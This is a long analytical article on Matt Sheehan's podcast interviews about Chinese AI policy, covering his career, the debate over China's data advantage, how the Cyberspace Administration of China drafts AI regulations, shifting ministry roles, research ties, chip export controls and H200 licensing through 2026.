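# Matt Sheehan's podcast interviews on Chinese AI policy

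## Who Matt Sheehan is and what he said in interviews before 2023

Matt Sheehan is an American researcher who studies how China develops, uses and regulates artificial intelligence. He is a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, and co-directs its U.S.-China AI Initiative, according to the Carnegie Endowment's profile, *Matt Sheehan*. He reads Chinese policy documents in the original and asks people in Chinese policy circles about the thinking behind them. In November 2026 he and Sophie Zhuang published *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, on how Chinese technologists and policy people had responded to calls to slow AI development. Since the late 2010s he has also explained his work on podcasts, mostly to listeners who follow either China or AI but not both.

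### From reporter to AI analyst

Sheehan came to China more or less by accident. He grew up in Palo Alto, went to Stanford and knew very little about the country when a summer job took him to Beijing in 2008, weeks before the Olympics. He told this story to the entrepreneur Rich Robinson in an episode of The Rich Robinson Show, *Exploring China's technological initiatives and innovation*. In 2010 he moved to Xi'an to teach English. Later he spent a year at an English-language Chinese television station, where the boss assured him there were no restrictions while everyone below the boss passed down the censorship orders. He quit, freelanced, and in 2013 became the Huffington Post's first China correspondent. (Carnegie's profile gives his employer as the World Post, a Huffington Post venture.)

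Chinese officials kept Sheehan waiting about seven months for a visa, and he spent that time in California, where he looked for stories about China and found many. After he moved back in 2016, he developed them into a book, *The Transpacific Experiment* (2019), which covers students, technology, Hollywood, green investment, real estate and local politics, according to the newsletter Sinocism's *Excerpt from The Transpacific Experiment*. He promoted the book on TechBuzz China's *The Transpacific Experiment*, recorded live at the launch on 13 August 2019, and nine days later on Sinica Podcast's *Matt Sheehan on 'Chinafornia'* (2019). He has also co-hosted a podcast, Heartland Mainland, about Iowa and China, and his site's *About Matt* page lists two of its episodes among his favorite work.

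Sheehan came to AI through Kai-Fu Lee, the investor and former head of Google China. While working on his own book, Sheehan helped a little with Lee's *AI Superpowers* (2018). From 2017 he worked almost only on Chinese AI, first at MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's in-house think tank, and then at Carnegie.

In an April 2026 interview with Grace Shao, *Matt Sheehan on China's AI Policies* (Differentiated Understanding), he divided that work into two phases. From 2017 to 2020 he compared American and Chinese capabilities. Beijing had just issued a national AI plan, Americans were seriously alarmed about Chinese AI for the first time, and he wanted to bring data to the debate. In 2021 he switched to regulation because Chinese officials had begun writing rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. He described the switch as a bet that if China stayed at or near the frontier of AI, its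 domestic rules would strongly shape its own industry, and the effects on safety, security and growth would then "ripple out internationally."

The interviews follow those dates with a lag. In the conversation with Robinson, held in the summer of 2021 judging by internal clues, he was still talking about data, talent and investment, and he did not bring up China's AI rules. They came up in the next interview, in late 2022.

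### The interviews and their transcripts

Five of the episodes have transcripts, which vary a lot in quality. The newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk published the cleanest, *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, an edited text of the AI half of a May 2026 conversation. *America and China Are Racing to Different AI Futures*, an episode of the Center for Humane Technology's podcast Your Undivided Attention, also has a transcript.

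The other three transcripts need more care, because their arguments are easy to follow but their exact wording is unreliable. Differentiated Understanding labels its transcript AI-generated. It renders the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, as "Anshun", and Xi Jinping's rise as the moment "she came to power". The Robinson transcript is complete but turns *guanxi* (personal connections) into "Goaisi". The worst transcript is of *The Transpacific Experiment With Matt Sheehan*, an episode of Ina O'Murchu's show Technologies Impacting Society. It turns Mao Zedong into "Malta, Dong" and a Chinese university, probably Zhejiang, into Georgetown.

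For the remaining episodes, including several on ChinaTalk, the written record is thinner. It is usually just show notes, which are good evidence of the topics discussed but not of what Sheehan thought about them, unless they quote him. The notes to *Matt Sheehan on Google in China*, from when the show was called ChinaEconTalk, describe him as a returning guest, so he had been on at least once before. In March 2023 he and his Carnegie colleague Hadrien Pouget appeared in a two-part discussion, which ChinaTalk wrote up for paying subscribers. *AI's Regulatory Future* (Welch and Schneider, 2023) covered research collaboration, and *TikTok Live Show + AI's Regulatory Future* (Welch and Schneider, 2023) covered regulation in Europe and China. Schneider's *How China Regulates AI* followed around August. Sheehan returned to the show at least once after that, on 12 May 2026, alongside the former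 White House China official Julian Gewirtz.

Show notes are also the record for these appearances:

- TechNode's *AI competitiveness* (2019), an episode of China Tech Investor
- U.S.-China Insights, from his MacroPolo years
- The Negotiation (2021), a business podcast
- The Gradient Podcast's *Matt Sheehan* (2022)
- Allen's *Mapping Chinese AI Regulation with Matt Sheehan*, on the AI Policy Podcast of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS)
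- High Capacity's *Is China Getting Worried About AI?* (2026)

| Date | Show | Host | Main subject | Written record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undated, MacroPolo years | ChinaTalk (as ChinaEconTalk) | Jordan Schneider | Google in China | Show notes |
| 1 Aug 2019 | TechNode, China Tech Investor | Elliott Zaagman, James Hull | Data and AI engineers in the US and China | Show notes |
| 13 Aug 2019 (recording) | TechBuzz China | Rui Ma | His book | Show notes |
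| 22 Aug 2019 | Sinica Podcast | Kaiser Kuo, Jeremy Goldkorn | His book; technology ties | Show notes with quotations |
| Undated, MacroPolo years | U.S.-China Insights | Not named | Splitting the two technology sectors | Show notes |
| Undated, MacroPolo years | O'Murchu, Technologies Impacting Society | Ina O'Murchu | Silicon Valley and China; AI | Garbled transcript |
| Jan 2021 | The Negotiation | Not named | Chinese technology to 2025 | Show notes with quotations |
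| Summer 2021 (apparent recording) | Robinson, The Rich Robinson Show | Rich Robinson | His career; data and AI | Error-prone transcript |
| 3 Nov 2022 | The Gradient Podcast | Daniel Bashir | AI strategy and governance | Timed outline |
| 9 and 22 Mar 2023 (write-ups) | ChinaTalk | Jordan Schneider | Research ties; EU and Chinese rules | Paywalled write-up |
| About Aug 2023 | ChinaTalk | Jordan Schneider | How China makes AI rules | Show notes |
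| 2 Apr 2025 | CSIS AI Policy Podcast | Gregory Allen | A decade of Chinese AI policy | Show notes with timestamps |
| Late 2025 | Your Undivided Attention | Tristan Harris | The idea of an AI race | Transcript |
| 27 Apr 2026 | Differentiated Understanding | Grace Shao | Jobs, regulation, safety | AI-generated transcript |
| 12 May 2026 | ChinaTalk | Jordan Schneider | AI safety before the Trump-Xi summit | Edited transcript of the AI half |
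| 29 May 2026 | High Capacity | Kyle Chan | Chinese worries about AI | Show notes |

### The argument over data

In the first phase, the main question was who was ahead in AI. A popular answer was that China would win because modern AI learns from examples, and China had more of them because it had more people online than any other country. The South China Morning Post's *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage?* summed up this view by calling data the new oil and China the new OPEC.

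Sheehan thought this was much too simple. He made the case at length in MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019), which splits data into five dimensions to assess who leads on each.

People usually had the quantity of data in mind, but Sheehan called China's population a misleading measure of it because companies learn from their users, wherever they live. WeChat had about 1.1 billion users, nearly all in China, while Facebook had 2.3 billion around the world. Chinese companies could grow faster at home, but American companies could eventually reach more users.

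He said China led in depth, meaning how much of a person's life the data covers, because urban Chinese used their phones for so many everyday activities, from bike rides to meals to appointments. He said it also led in access to data from public spaces because of its street cameras, though many of them had no AI attached.

The United States led in the diversity of its data, which matters because a face-recognition system trained on a billion Chinese faces may do badly in Ethiopia or Norway. It also led in quality, by which Sheehan meant both accuracy and structure. If officials have fudged past pollution readings, a smog-warning system trained on those readings will learn the wrong patterns. A medical AI can be trained on a consistent digital database of symptoms and diagnoses, but not on thousands of handwritten slips. American hospitals, companies and public agencies had been digitizing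 their records for much longer than Chinese ones.

The 2019 scorecard was roughly a draw. Sheehan gave a simpler version of the argument when he recounted it to Shao in 2026. He said his pushback was always that American corporations owned well-structured data and already used it, whereas Chinese firms had often pirated their business software or never digitized in the same way. That was a good point, but it was only one of his five dimensions, and the original paper was more favorable to China than his later account.

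The paper seriously weakens the idea that population settles the matter, but it doesn't establish an American lead, and Sheehan didn't claim it did. He called the rankings "relatively subjective" and asked readers for ways to measure the dimensions. He also noted that AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from the AI lab DeepMind, had learned by generating its own data in simulation. If such methods spread, he wrote, user data would become less valuable, while advanced chips and research talent would become more valuable.

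Something like that did happen, though in a different way. The chatbots of the 2020s were first trained on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the open web, and the number of WeChat users no longer seemed decisive. Later interviews rely on other terms. *Compute* is the computing power, mostly from advanced chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. *AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. An *open-weight model* is a model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

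### Research or application

Besides data, Lee's case for China rested on his view of deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. As Sheehan explained it to Robinson, Lee believed that deep learning was the big breakthrough and that the remaining work was to apply it everywhere. Chinese companies were very good at applying technology. But if deep learning was only the start, America's strength in basic research counted for more.

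Sheehan would not pick a side. When O'Murchu asked him whether the sheer number of Chinese engineers would decide the contest, he said it depended on which of those two futures arrived. He had a figure for research, where American institutions gave more than half of the oral presentations at leading AI conferences. But he had no good data on the quality of the average Chinese engineer and said he was hesitant to make claims without any. His answer is less satisfying than Lee's, but it has aged well, because deep learning went on to advance a great deal and any forecast that assumed it would level off would have been wrong.

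He was more willing to generalize about how Chinese technology grows. The Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, gave local internet companies room to grow before American giants could crush them. He told O'Murchu that most venture capital was private and that the state spent heavily on what it knew how to do, such as constructing buildings for startup incubators. Many of the incubators failed, and some were closer to real estate schemes. He still thought the spending could work, because even wasteful spending can bring together enough people and capital to get an industry going. He saw impatience as the weakness. Google was working on self-driving cars a decade or more before they could make money, while Chinese founders were chasing fortunes they might make in six months.

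### Ties with Silicon Valley, and what to give up for stability

Before 2021, Sheehan talked about the connections between the United States and China at least as much as about their competition. He used the name "Silicon Valley's China Paradox" for the situation between about 2010 and 2018, when people, money and ideas moved freely across the Pacific but each country's big internet companies could hardly operate in the other's market. In a remark that Sinica Podcast quoted in its notes, he said Washington was now resolving the paradox by "tearing apart many of those links at the ground level".

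Sheehan told Robinson he would block Chinese companies from buying American chip startups, because he saw little upside for the United States. He viewed Chinese AI researchers differently, since the best of those who came to America to study mostly stayed. The Negotiation quoted him as saying he expected chip controls to do little damage within five years but to put "a bit of a cap" on China's progress later.

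On Google's chances of bringing its search engine back to China, the subject of the ChinaEconTalk episode, only the questions survive in writing.

In their interview, Robinson worried that European-style data protection would leave countries unable to compete, because their companies would have less data to build on. Sheehan granted that such rules could make life harder for startups. But he said he put social stability above many other things, and joked that this was the Chinese side of him. If data collection had contributed to America's recent political turmoil, he would accept "a slight discount" on how well American algorithms performed. He reasoned that a country has to hold together to compete with China over the long run.

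He was talking about the United States, but the line is easy to mistake for praise of Chinese policy, particularly because the episode's summary garbles it. His point depended on a condition he didn't try to prove, and he didn't say how big a discount he would take. Still, the remark shows him treating regulation as part of the competition before it became his main subject in interviews.

Sheehan spoke to Daniel Bashir on The Gradient Podcast in an episode released on 3 November 2022. According to the episode outline, they spent about five minutes on China's recent AI governance initiatives and a few more on how China's stated AI ethics fit with its actual use of AI. A segment of about two minutes followed, titled "The US can learn from both Chinese and European regulators", but the outline doesn't include the specific lessons. They spent more than twice as long on semiconductors as on the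 Chinese governance initiatives. The US government had announced sweeping new chip controls a month earlier.

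## How Chinese AI rules are made, as he explained it from 2023

On 29 August 2023, Sheehan spent most of an hour on ChinaTalk explaining how China writes its AI rules. In the show notes, Schneider asks how "the public, corporations, academia and civil society" come to influence some of China's most important regulations, and where its approach is heading. They discussed Sheehan's paper *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), which had come out seven weeks earlier and answers both questions at length.

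Sheehan argued against two responses to Chinese AI regulations that he saw abroad. Analysts dismissed the regulations as meaningless because the Communist Party can ignore its own rules. American politicians cited them as a reason to hurry, usually without discussing what the rules required.

### What companies have to do

The paper focuses on three regulations from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), an internet regulator that Beijing set up in 2014. The CAC's main job is controlling online content.

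The first, from December 2021, covers recommendation algorithms, the software that picks what people see in news feeds and shopping apps. It requires platforms to "actively transmit positive energy" and to adjust lists of trending topics by hand to fit official values. It also lets users switch recommendations off and bars unreasonable price discrimination. The term "artificial intelligence" doesn't appear in it.

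The second, from November 2022, covers *deep synthesis*, the Chinese regulatory term for AI-generated or AI-altered media, including deepfakes. Providers must register users under their real names and label content that could mislead the public. If someone edits another person's face or voice, the provider must remind them to get that person's consent. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after officials signed this rule. The rule technically covered chatbots, since it mentioned generated text, but its drafters were mostly worried about fake videos.

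So in April 2023 the CAC published a new draft regulation, this time on generative AI, that would have made developers responsible for the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data. A company that trains a chatbot on text from millions of websites can't promise that. The final version, published in July, was much less strict.

All three rules rely on the same tool, a government registry of algorithms. Companies describe how an algorithm works and the data used to train it, and they submit their own security assessment. Some companies had to file more than five times for a single app because it contained several algorithms.

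This is officially a filing system, but it has come to work more like licensing. In a follow-up paper, *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), Sheehan explained that regulators began to withhold acceptance of generative AI filings until they were satisfied with the model. A draft technical standard from October 2023 required that objectionable material make up less than 4% of each training dataset and that more than 90% of a model's answers to sensitive prompts be acceptable. Sensitive topics included politics, ideology, race and gender, so testing before release in China has largely meant testing what a model will say.

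In 2026 Sheehan summarized these duties on Differentiated Understanding, saying that companies have to register their models, test them before deployment and label AI-generated images in various contexts. A separate regulation from March 2025 had extended the labeling duty. Since September 2025, providers have had to add visible labels as well as hidden ones in a file's metadata.

### How a complaint becomes a clause

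Sheehan describes the process as a "policy funnel" with four layers. First, something changes in the real world, such as a new app or a scandal. Xi Jinping's priorities and party ideology then determine whether it counts as a problem. Scholars, journalists, think tanks and companies argue about what to do, in a layer he calls the "world of ideas", and finally the bureaucracy writes the rule. Proposals move back and forth between the layers, and he thought most of the work on AI rules had happened in the last two.

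He builds this picture by working backward from the finished regulation. He picks out an unusual term or a clause that seems out of place and looks for its earliest appearances in state media, research and policy reports. He also talks to people who advised on the drafting.

The term "algorithmic recommendation" led him to Toutiao, a news app from ByteDance, which later created TikTok. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder told a business magazine that Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief. The People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, replied within days that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. In September 2017 its website attacked recommendation algorithms three days in a row, and in April 2018 the CAC made app stores remove Toutiao for three weeks. The party had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, and officials wanted that control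 back now that an algorithm was choosing the stories.

Article 20 of the same regulation requires platforms to protect the pay and rest of workers whose schedules are set by algorithms. Content control doesn't explain this clause, and the CAC has no obvious interest in labor rights. Sheehan traced it to a September 2020 article in the magazine *Renwu*, which drew on Chinese sociologists' work to show how delivery apps pushed riders to run red lights. The article went viral. China's cabinet called for changes to the apps' algorithms in July 2021, and the CAC put worker protections in its draft a month later. Advisers who had worked on the regulation told Sheehan that the protections were added because of the article and the outcry that followed.

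This is his best-supported case, because he has the sequence of events and accounts from people involved. It also shows how narrow public influence can be, since officials responded to angry readers while police often detained the leaders of delivery workers' strikes. An engineering manager at one of the platforms told Sheehan that changing the algorithm had become a top priority. Sheehan did not establish whether riders were better off, and he cited anecdotal evidence that their work was still grueling.

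The CAC depends on outsiders partly because it has limited technical and legal expertise. The Wall Street Journal reported that when CAC officials met ByteDance about the company's algorithms, they understood so little of the detail that ByteDance's staff had to use metaphors. The CAC may consult more than a hundred experts on one regulation and ask some of them to draft passages. It circulates the draft among its own bureaus, sends it to other ministries, releases it for public comment, and then returns it to the ministries.

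The method sometimes turns up more than one possible source. The legal scholar Liu Deliang called for an algorithm registry in 2016, after a student died following a bogus treatment he had found through an ad on the search engine Baidu. Years later, an expert the CAC consulted pointed to New York City's directory of algorithms used by city agencies. Either could have inspired the registry, and Sheehan left the question open.

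### Tencent and the word "deepfake"

On Your Undivided Attention in December 2025, Tristan Harris asked Sheehan how anyone outside China could know where its policies come from. Sheehan answered with an example. Chinese officials had been discussing how to regulate deepfakes, and Tencent, which owns WeChat and has a lot of money in games and entertainment, didn't like its future products being called that. It began publishing reports that promoted "deep synthesis" as a better name and stressed the technology's benefits, and the name became the title of a regulation.

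The documents support much of his account. In May 2020, Tencent's in-house think tank published a report that called "deepfake" an "amateur and unscientific" label for all AI-generated content. Chinese state media had never used "deep synthesis" before then. That December, a directive from the party's Central Committee still said "deepfakes", but the draft the CAC published in January 2022 did not use the term.

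What happened in between is less clear. Sheehan told the Center for Humane Technology's listeners that "we see just very directly" how the term traveled from Tencent into official discussions. Nearly two years earlier, he had written that how it entered the drafting process "remains a mystery". Tencent's government relations staff may have pushed for it, or regulators may have picked up a word already in use. The podcast version is easier to follow but leaves out this uncertainty.

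It also leaves out the possibility that the plan backfired. To show how useful the technology could be, Tencent's report described many kinds of generated media besides face swaps, and the CAC adopted that broad scope along with the name. Tencent may therefore have helped bring AI-generated text and image enhancement under a rule that started with fake videos. Sheehan added that regulators may have planned a broad rule anyway.

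The scope mattered later. In The China Project's *China's draft regulations on generative AI, with Kendra Schaefer and Jeremy Daum*, the host credited Daum with pointing out that the deep synthesis rules were the "direct ancestor" of the 2023 draft. So Tencent probably supplied the vocabulary for an important line of regulation, but it's much less clear that the company got the regulation it wanted.

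Companies have also resisted more directly. ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* cites Financial Times reporting that Alibaba and Tencent refused to hand over customers' loan data, as an example of business pushback against China's social credit system.

### Xi Jinping as a backstop

Harris had opened that conversation by asking for the most persistent American misconception about AI in China. Sheehan said it was the idea that Xi personally dictates AI policy. He didn't dispute that Xi is the most powerful Chinese leader since Mao, but he said most decisions about AI involve a level of detail that Xi and other senior officials never get to. He called them "the ultimate backstop" because they can stop anything they know about and oppose, though they usually have no opinion on the details of a regulation.

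The 2023 paper gave two reasons for thinking so. State media often describe Xi as directing policy in other areas, but they had not done so for the AI rules. Sheehan also thought the rules lacked the usual signs of Xi's involvement, above all a hard line on difficult trade-offs. Both arguments rest on the absence of signs, and neither rules out a private instruction. The delivery workers' clause is better evidence because it can be traced to a source other than Xi.

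Sheehan grants that Xi sometimes decides things himself. In 2023 his examples included China's strict COVID lockdowns and the cancelled stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate. In 2026 he told Shao that "a lot of this" had happened between 2020 and 2022, again citing COVID policy, but said AI policy did not work that way.

That exception is a little awkward for his argument, because the CAC wrote its first two AI regulations in those same years. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, he and Scott Singer describe the two regulations as the signature policies of a "Crackdown Era" shaped by Xi's political priorities. Those priorities could have influenced a clause that Xi knew nothing about. For example, the final rule on recommendation algorithms barred companies from using them for monopolistic practices. Sheehan thought China's market regulator had probably asked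 for that clause, during an antitrust campaign that followed Xi's pledge of "common prosperity".

"Backstop" therefore seems too weak. The 2023 paper also describes Xi as setting the "direction of travel", and that fits the evidence better.

Outsiders can check only some of this account, because most drafting happens behind closed doors. Sheehan relies partly on advisers who took part in it. They know things that no document contains, but each saw only some of the process and may overrate their own contribution. When Harris raised the possibility of a secret Chinese project to build advanced AI, Sheehan said it was important to acknowledge "how much we don't know and can't know", and the same caution applies to his account of how the rules are written.

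### Which ministry was in charge

By 2026 Sheehan was organizing this history around the agencies that had led it. When Shao asked him who regulates whom, he went through them in order.

From 2017 to 2020, the ministries that promote technology led AI policy. China's cabinet issued the national AI plan of 2017, but "people who are in the know" say the Ministry of Science and Technology largely drafted and pushed it. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handled industrial uses. From 2020 or 2021 until 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) took over and wrote the binding rules. Sheehan called the CAC the "bad cop" of technology policy.

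The third agency is the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which grew out of the old state planning system. It has money to give out, including for computing projects, but few direct connections to AI. Sheehan said that China's top leaders decided, probably in the second half of 2023 and into 2024, that AI policy had become too focused on control. The economy was weak, and ChatGPT had shown that China was behind. The leaders gave the NDRC the job of coordinating the other ministries and giving more weight to growth.

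Sheehan introduced this account as "what I was told" and said he felt pretty confident about it, but that the details of the NDRC's role were "shrouded in secrecy". Outsiders can, however, see which agencies signed each regulation. The CAC issued all three drafts alone and brought in other agencies for the final versions.

| Regulation | Draft | Final version | Who signed the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
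| Recommendation algorithms | 27 Aug 2021 | 31 Dec 2021 | CAC, industry ministry, public security ministry, market regulator |
| Deep synthesis | 28 Jan 2022 | 25 Nov 2022 | CAC, industry ministry, public security ministry |
| Generative AI | 11 Apr 2023 | July 2023 | CAC, NDRC, five other bodies |

The NDRC, previously absent from the list of signatories, now appeared second. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, the order of signatures is one measure of influence in the Chinese system, and it affects budgets and careers. The list is therefore good evidence that the NDRC had gained standing, but it doesn't confirm that the leadership had asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy. The NDRC also signed slightly earlier than the dates Sheehan gave Shao, though his dates were approximate.

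The NDRC's arrival is at most part of the reason the generative AI rule became milder. Chinese scholars had held roundtables and published specific changes they wanted, and Baidu and other companies had lobbied quietly. The weak economy helped their case. Growth had fallen to 3.1% in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. Zhang Linghan, a leading scholar of AI law, titled her analysis "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," a phrase common in party circles.

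In July 2023, Sheehan described the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) as the hub of AI regulation but doubted that it could keep that position once rules moved beyond online content. He thought the science ministry might regain influence. He did not foresee the role that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) would later play, and he did not list it among the bodies to watch.

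The CSIS episode of 2 April 2025 falls between the two accounts. Allen's outline lists the evolution of Chinese AI policymaking over a decade at 6:45, the institutions shaping it "today" at 44:30, and AI safety about six minutes later. The outline doesn't name any ministries, but it shows the subject widening from three regulations to a longer history in which the leading institutions change.

Sheehan and Singer set out that history in full three months later. They argued that Beijing loosens control when it feels technologically behind and tightens it when it feels strong. They said the state of the economy had usually favored the same choice. That changed in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones while China's economy was still weak. They called the new period the "Crossroads Era" and listed its key agency as "TBD".

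When Sheehan spoke to Shao a year later, he had dropped the crossroads and treated everything since 2023 as one period of rebalancing toward development. Shao wasn't sure the past year belonged in it, because the mood among investors had shifted. Sheehan replied that his periods described the government's attitude, and that there had been "tons of sort of wiggles" along the way. That answer is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, since a new restriction could be either a wiggle or the start of another crackdown.

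Sheehan's clearest prediction in 2023 was that a draft national AI law could appear in late 2023 or 2024 and tie the separate regulations together. China's cabinet had just announced that it would start preparing one. By July 2025, he and Singer were writing that China had delayed the law and was making incremental changes to its existing rules instead. He told Shao in 2026 that China had passed eight or nine AI measures, the newest on AI companions. He thought this practice had made Chinese regulators more sophisticated.

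## Research ties, chip controls and the idea of a race, 2023 to 2026

By March 2023 many American policymakers wanted to cut research ties with China. Sheehan argued on ChinaTalk, alongside his Carnegie colleague Hadrien Pouget, that they misunderstood what this would achieve. The United States and China published more AI research than any other countries and were each other's biggest research partners. In the transcript from Welch and Schneider, Sheehan estimates that they did almost five times as much joint work as the next pair of countries.

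Sheehan dated US-China research ties to the late 1990s, when Microsoft opened a research lab in Beijing under Kai-Fu Lee. Americans considered China so far behind that few saw a problem. The lab later trained many future founders and technology chiefs of Chinese companies. In 2017, Sheehan said, American opinion swung from one extreme to the other. People who had believed China could never catch up without free speech or free markets now believed it would lead the world by 2030 because Xi Jinping had said so. US officials noticed the research ties at about the same time, decided that these ties explained China's rise, and wanted to end them.

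Sheehan objected that AI knowledge doesn't depend much on co-authorship. Researchers post papers online as soon as they finish them, often before peer review, and other people can usually reproduce the results. "Those results live on the internet for everyone in the world to access," he said. Anyone with the coding skills, data and compute can build on a paper without meeting its authors.

That is a good argument about published papers, but it barely covers what people learn by working together, which Sheehan's own example of the Microsoft lab suggests is a lot. It also depends on researchers continuing to publish, and Schneider doubted they would. Pouget said companies had accepted openness because it attracted talent and few of the results could make money, but that ChatGPT had changed that. Sheehan added that some researchers also wanted to keep powerful models closed for safety reasons.

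Schneider bet that the open culture would lose, and at the big American companies it largely has. Webster (2026) observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that US AI companies keep even their older models closed, while Chinese companies release some of their best.

### Chip controls that leak and still bind

Reproducing the results of a freely available paper takes computing power, which the US government has concentrated on restricting. In October 2022 it barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. According to the newsletter AI Central, it then tightened the rules every year under President Biden, partly to cover chips that companies had modified to stay under the limits.

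Sheehan explained these controls to Tristan Harris in the 18 December 2025 episode of Your Undivided Attention. He called them very imperfect, mentioning smuggling and Nvidia's constant efforts to work around them, but said they had left Chinese companies and the Chinese government with much less compute than American companies could get.

Later reporting supports both points. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) describe what they heard around the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. Practitioners said Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the leading foreign ones. Chinese labs therefore still trained their most advanced models largely on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which they used through partners outside China. Graylin called the shortage "a managed condition rather than a crisis". The shortage also fits Sheehan's 2021 guess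 that chip controls would slow China in the long run, although he made it before Washington wrote the 2022 rules.

Sheehan didn't tell Harris whether he thought the controls were wise. In July 2026 an article in Lawfare called them a cautionary tale because the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed anyway. It cited the growth of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, from under 2% of traffic to about 61% of usage among the top models. That figure mostly measures popularity, and a cheap model can be popular without matching the best American ones. Supporters of the controls reply that the two-generation gap in chips is what they wanted. Settling the argument would require knowing how good Chinese models would be with unlimited chips.

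### Would China hide an AGI project?

Harris was worried about a race to AGI in which the winner gets a permanent advantage. He asked how outsiders would know if China were secretly putting a Manhattan Project's worth of money into DeepSeek. He noted that the authorities had started tracking DeepSeek employees' passports, much as a government might do with nuclear scientists.

Sheehan based his answer on China's shortage of leading chips. Even if China had five million of them, a figure he thought was probably too high, a government that wanted to reach AGI first would gather them in one place. Chinese leaders were instead promoting *AI Plus*, the national plan to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and other sectors, and telling local officials to subsidize applications that made sense in their areas. Because those applications also need chips, and China probably didn't have enough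 for both goals, he concluded that Beijing was betting on applications.

His fellow guest, the technology analyst Selina Xu, said the AI Plus plan doesn't mention AGI. She also thought nobody could smuggle in enough chips for such a project without intelligence agencies or Nvidia noticing.

Sheehan attached several caveats. He could not rule out that officials were slowly accumulating chips for a giant data center somewhere "deep in a bunker in Western China", and he said a lot depended on how many chips the project would need. He also said DeepSeek's founder does believe in AGI and, judging by his public statements, thinks about it much as OpenAI's Sam Altman does. But the founder has to work within limits on compute and talent, and with a government that has other priorities.

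The inference is reasonable but weaker than it seems, because a government hiding an AGI project would presumably keep publishing ordinary industrial policy like AI Plus. AI Plus and a hidden AGI project also may not compete for the same chips. Triolo expects companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba to move everyday use of their models to Huawei hardware first and keep their biggest training runs on Nvidia's. If domestic chips are good enough for hospitals and factories, AI Plus would take little from an AGI project that stockpiles foreign ones.

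Better evidence came in 2026, when China had the chance to buy more American chips and hesitated.

### The H200 licenses

The Trump administration relaxed the controls in January 2026, the same month as the episode. New licensing rules made it possible again to sell Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip from the generation before Blackwell, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*.

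The Commerce Department approved AI chip exports to China much faster than companies delivered the chips. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips, and the department cleared 879,868 from Nvidia and AMD, according to congressional records covered in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent was allowed 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. The records cover December 2025 through May 2026 and label the entries "Approved, not shipped," according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

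Kessler pressed his own staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, so American reluctance doesn't explain the delay. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at the advisory firm Trivium China, said on the firm's podcast in July that Beijing had held back purchases to promote self-sufficiency while Chinese AI firms pleaded for as many chips as they could get.

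Small numbers of H200s had arrived by August, under import licenses that Beijing granted case by case. Most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. In November, Nvidia stopped shipping its licensed chips to China after selling $2.4 billion worth in its latest quarter, Betz reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026).

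Beijing's decision to pass up many of those chips to help its own chipmakers supports Sheehan's conclusion better than AI Plus does, because a government rushing to build AGI would have wanted them immediately. The decision also makes part of his explanation out of date. In December 2025 he attributed China's shortage largely to US export controls, but by the following summer Beijing's own import policy was contributing to it.

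Chinese companies are still competing at the frontier. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and independent evaluators ranked it third among all model families on several composite benchmarks, according to AKE's *China* (2026). Graylin also found that Chinese labs do have AGI as a goal, though they mean something "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one aim among several. The evidence counts against the state-run sprint to AGI that Harris feared, but there is a commercial race between companies, some of whose founders want AGI.

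### Short of cash

Sheehan thinks Americans greatly overestimate how much money Chinese AI companies have. He told Harris that a lack of funding was one of their biggest obstacles, especially for startups. Chinese venture capital only took off around 2010, and it largely collapsed around 2022 because of COVID, the government's crackdown on technology companies and early investments that never paid off. He said total venture investment had fallen every year since 2021 and was falling even in AI.

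The government couldn't easily fill the gap. Local governments had lost a lot of revenue when the property bubble burst, and Beijing had to help them out.

He named DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba as exceptions. DeepSeek grew out of a quantitative trading firm and could fund itself, while Tencent and Alibaba could fund AI from their other businesses. He also thought robotics startups were probably in a bubble.

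In April 2026 Grace Shao told Sheehan on Differentiated Understanding that most Chinese AI startups would rather not take money from local governments, because it ties them to official goals. Sheehan agreed and added that some founders feared they could go to jail if they took state money and lost it. He had heard this directly from someone, but he didn't claim that it happened to entrepreneurs everywhere. He explained that local officials had learned about investing from real estate, where they expected steady returns, and weren't used to the idea that most startups fail.

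He did not say that the state was absent. Z.ai, one of the leading model developers, earned a significant share of its revenue, perhaps 40%, from custom work for state-owned companies and local governments, so the state is an important customer even where it isn't an investor.

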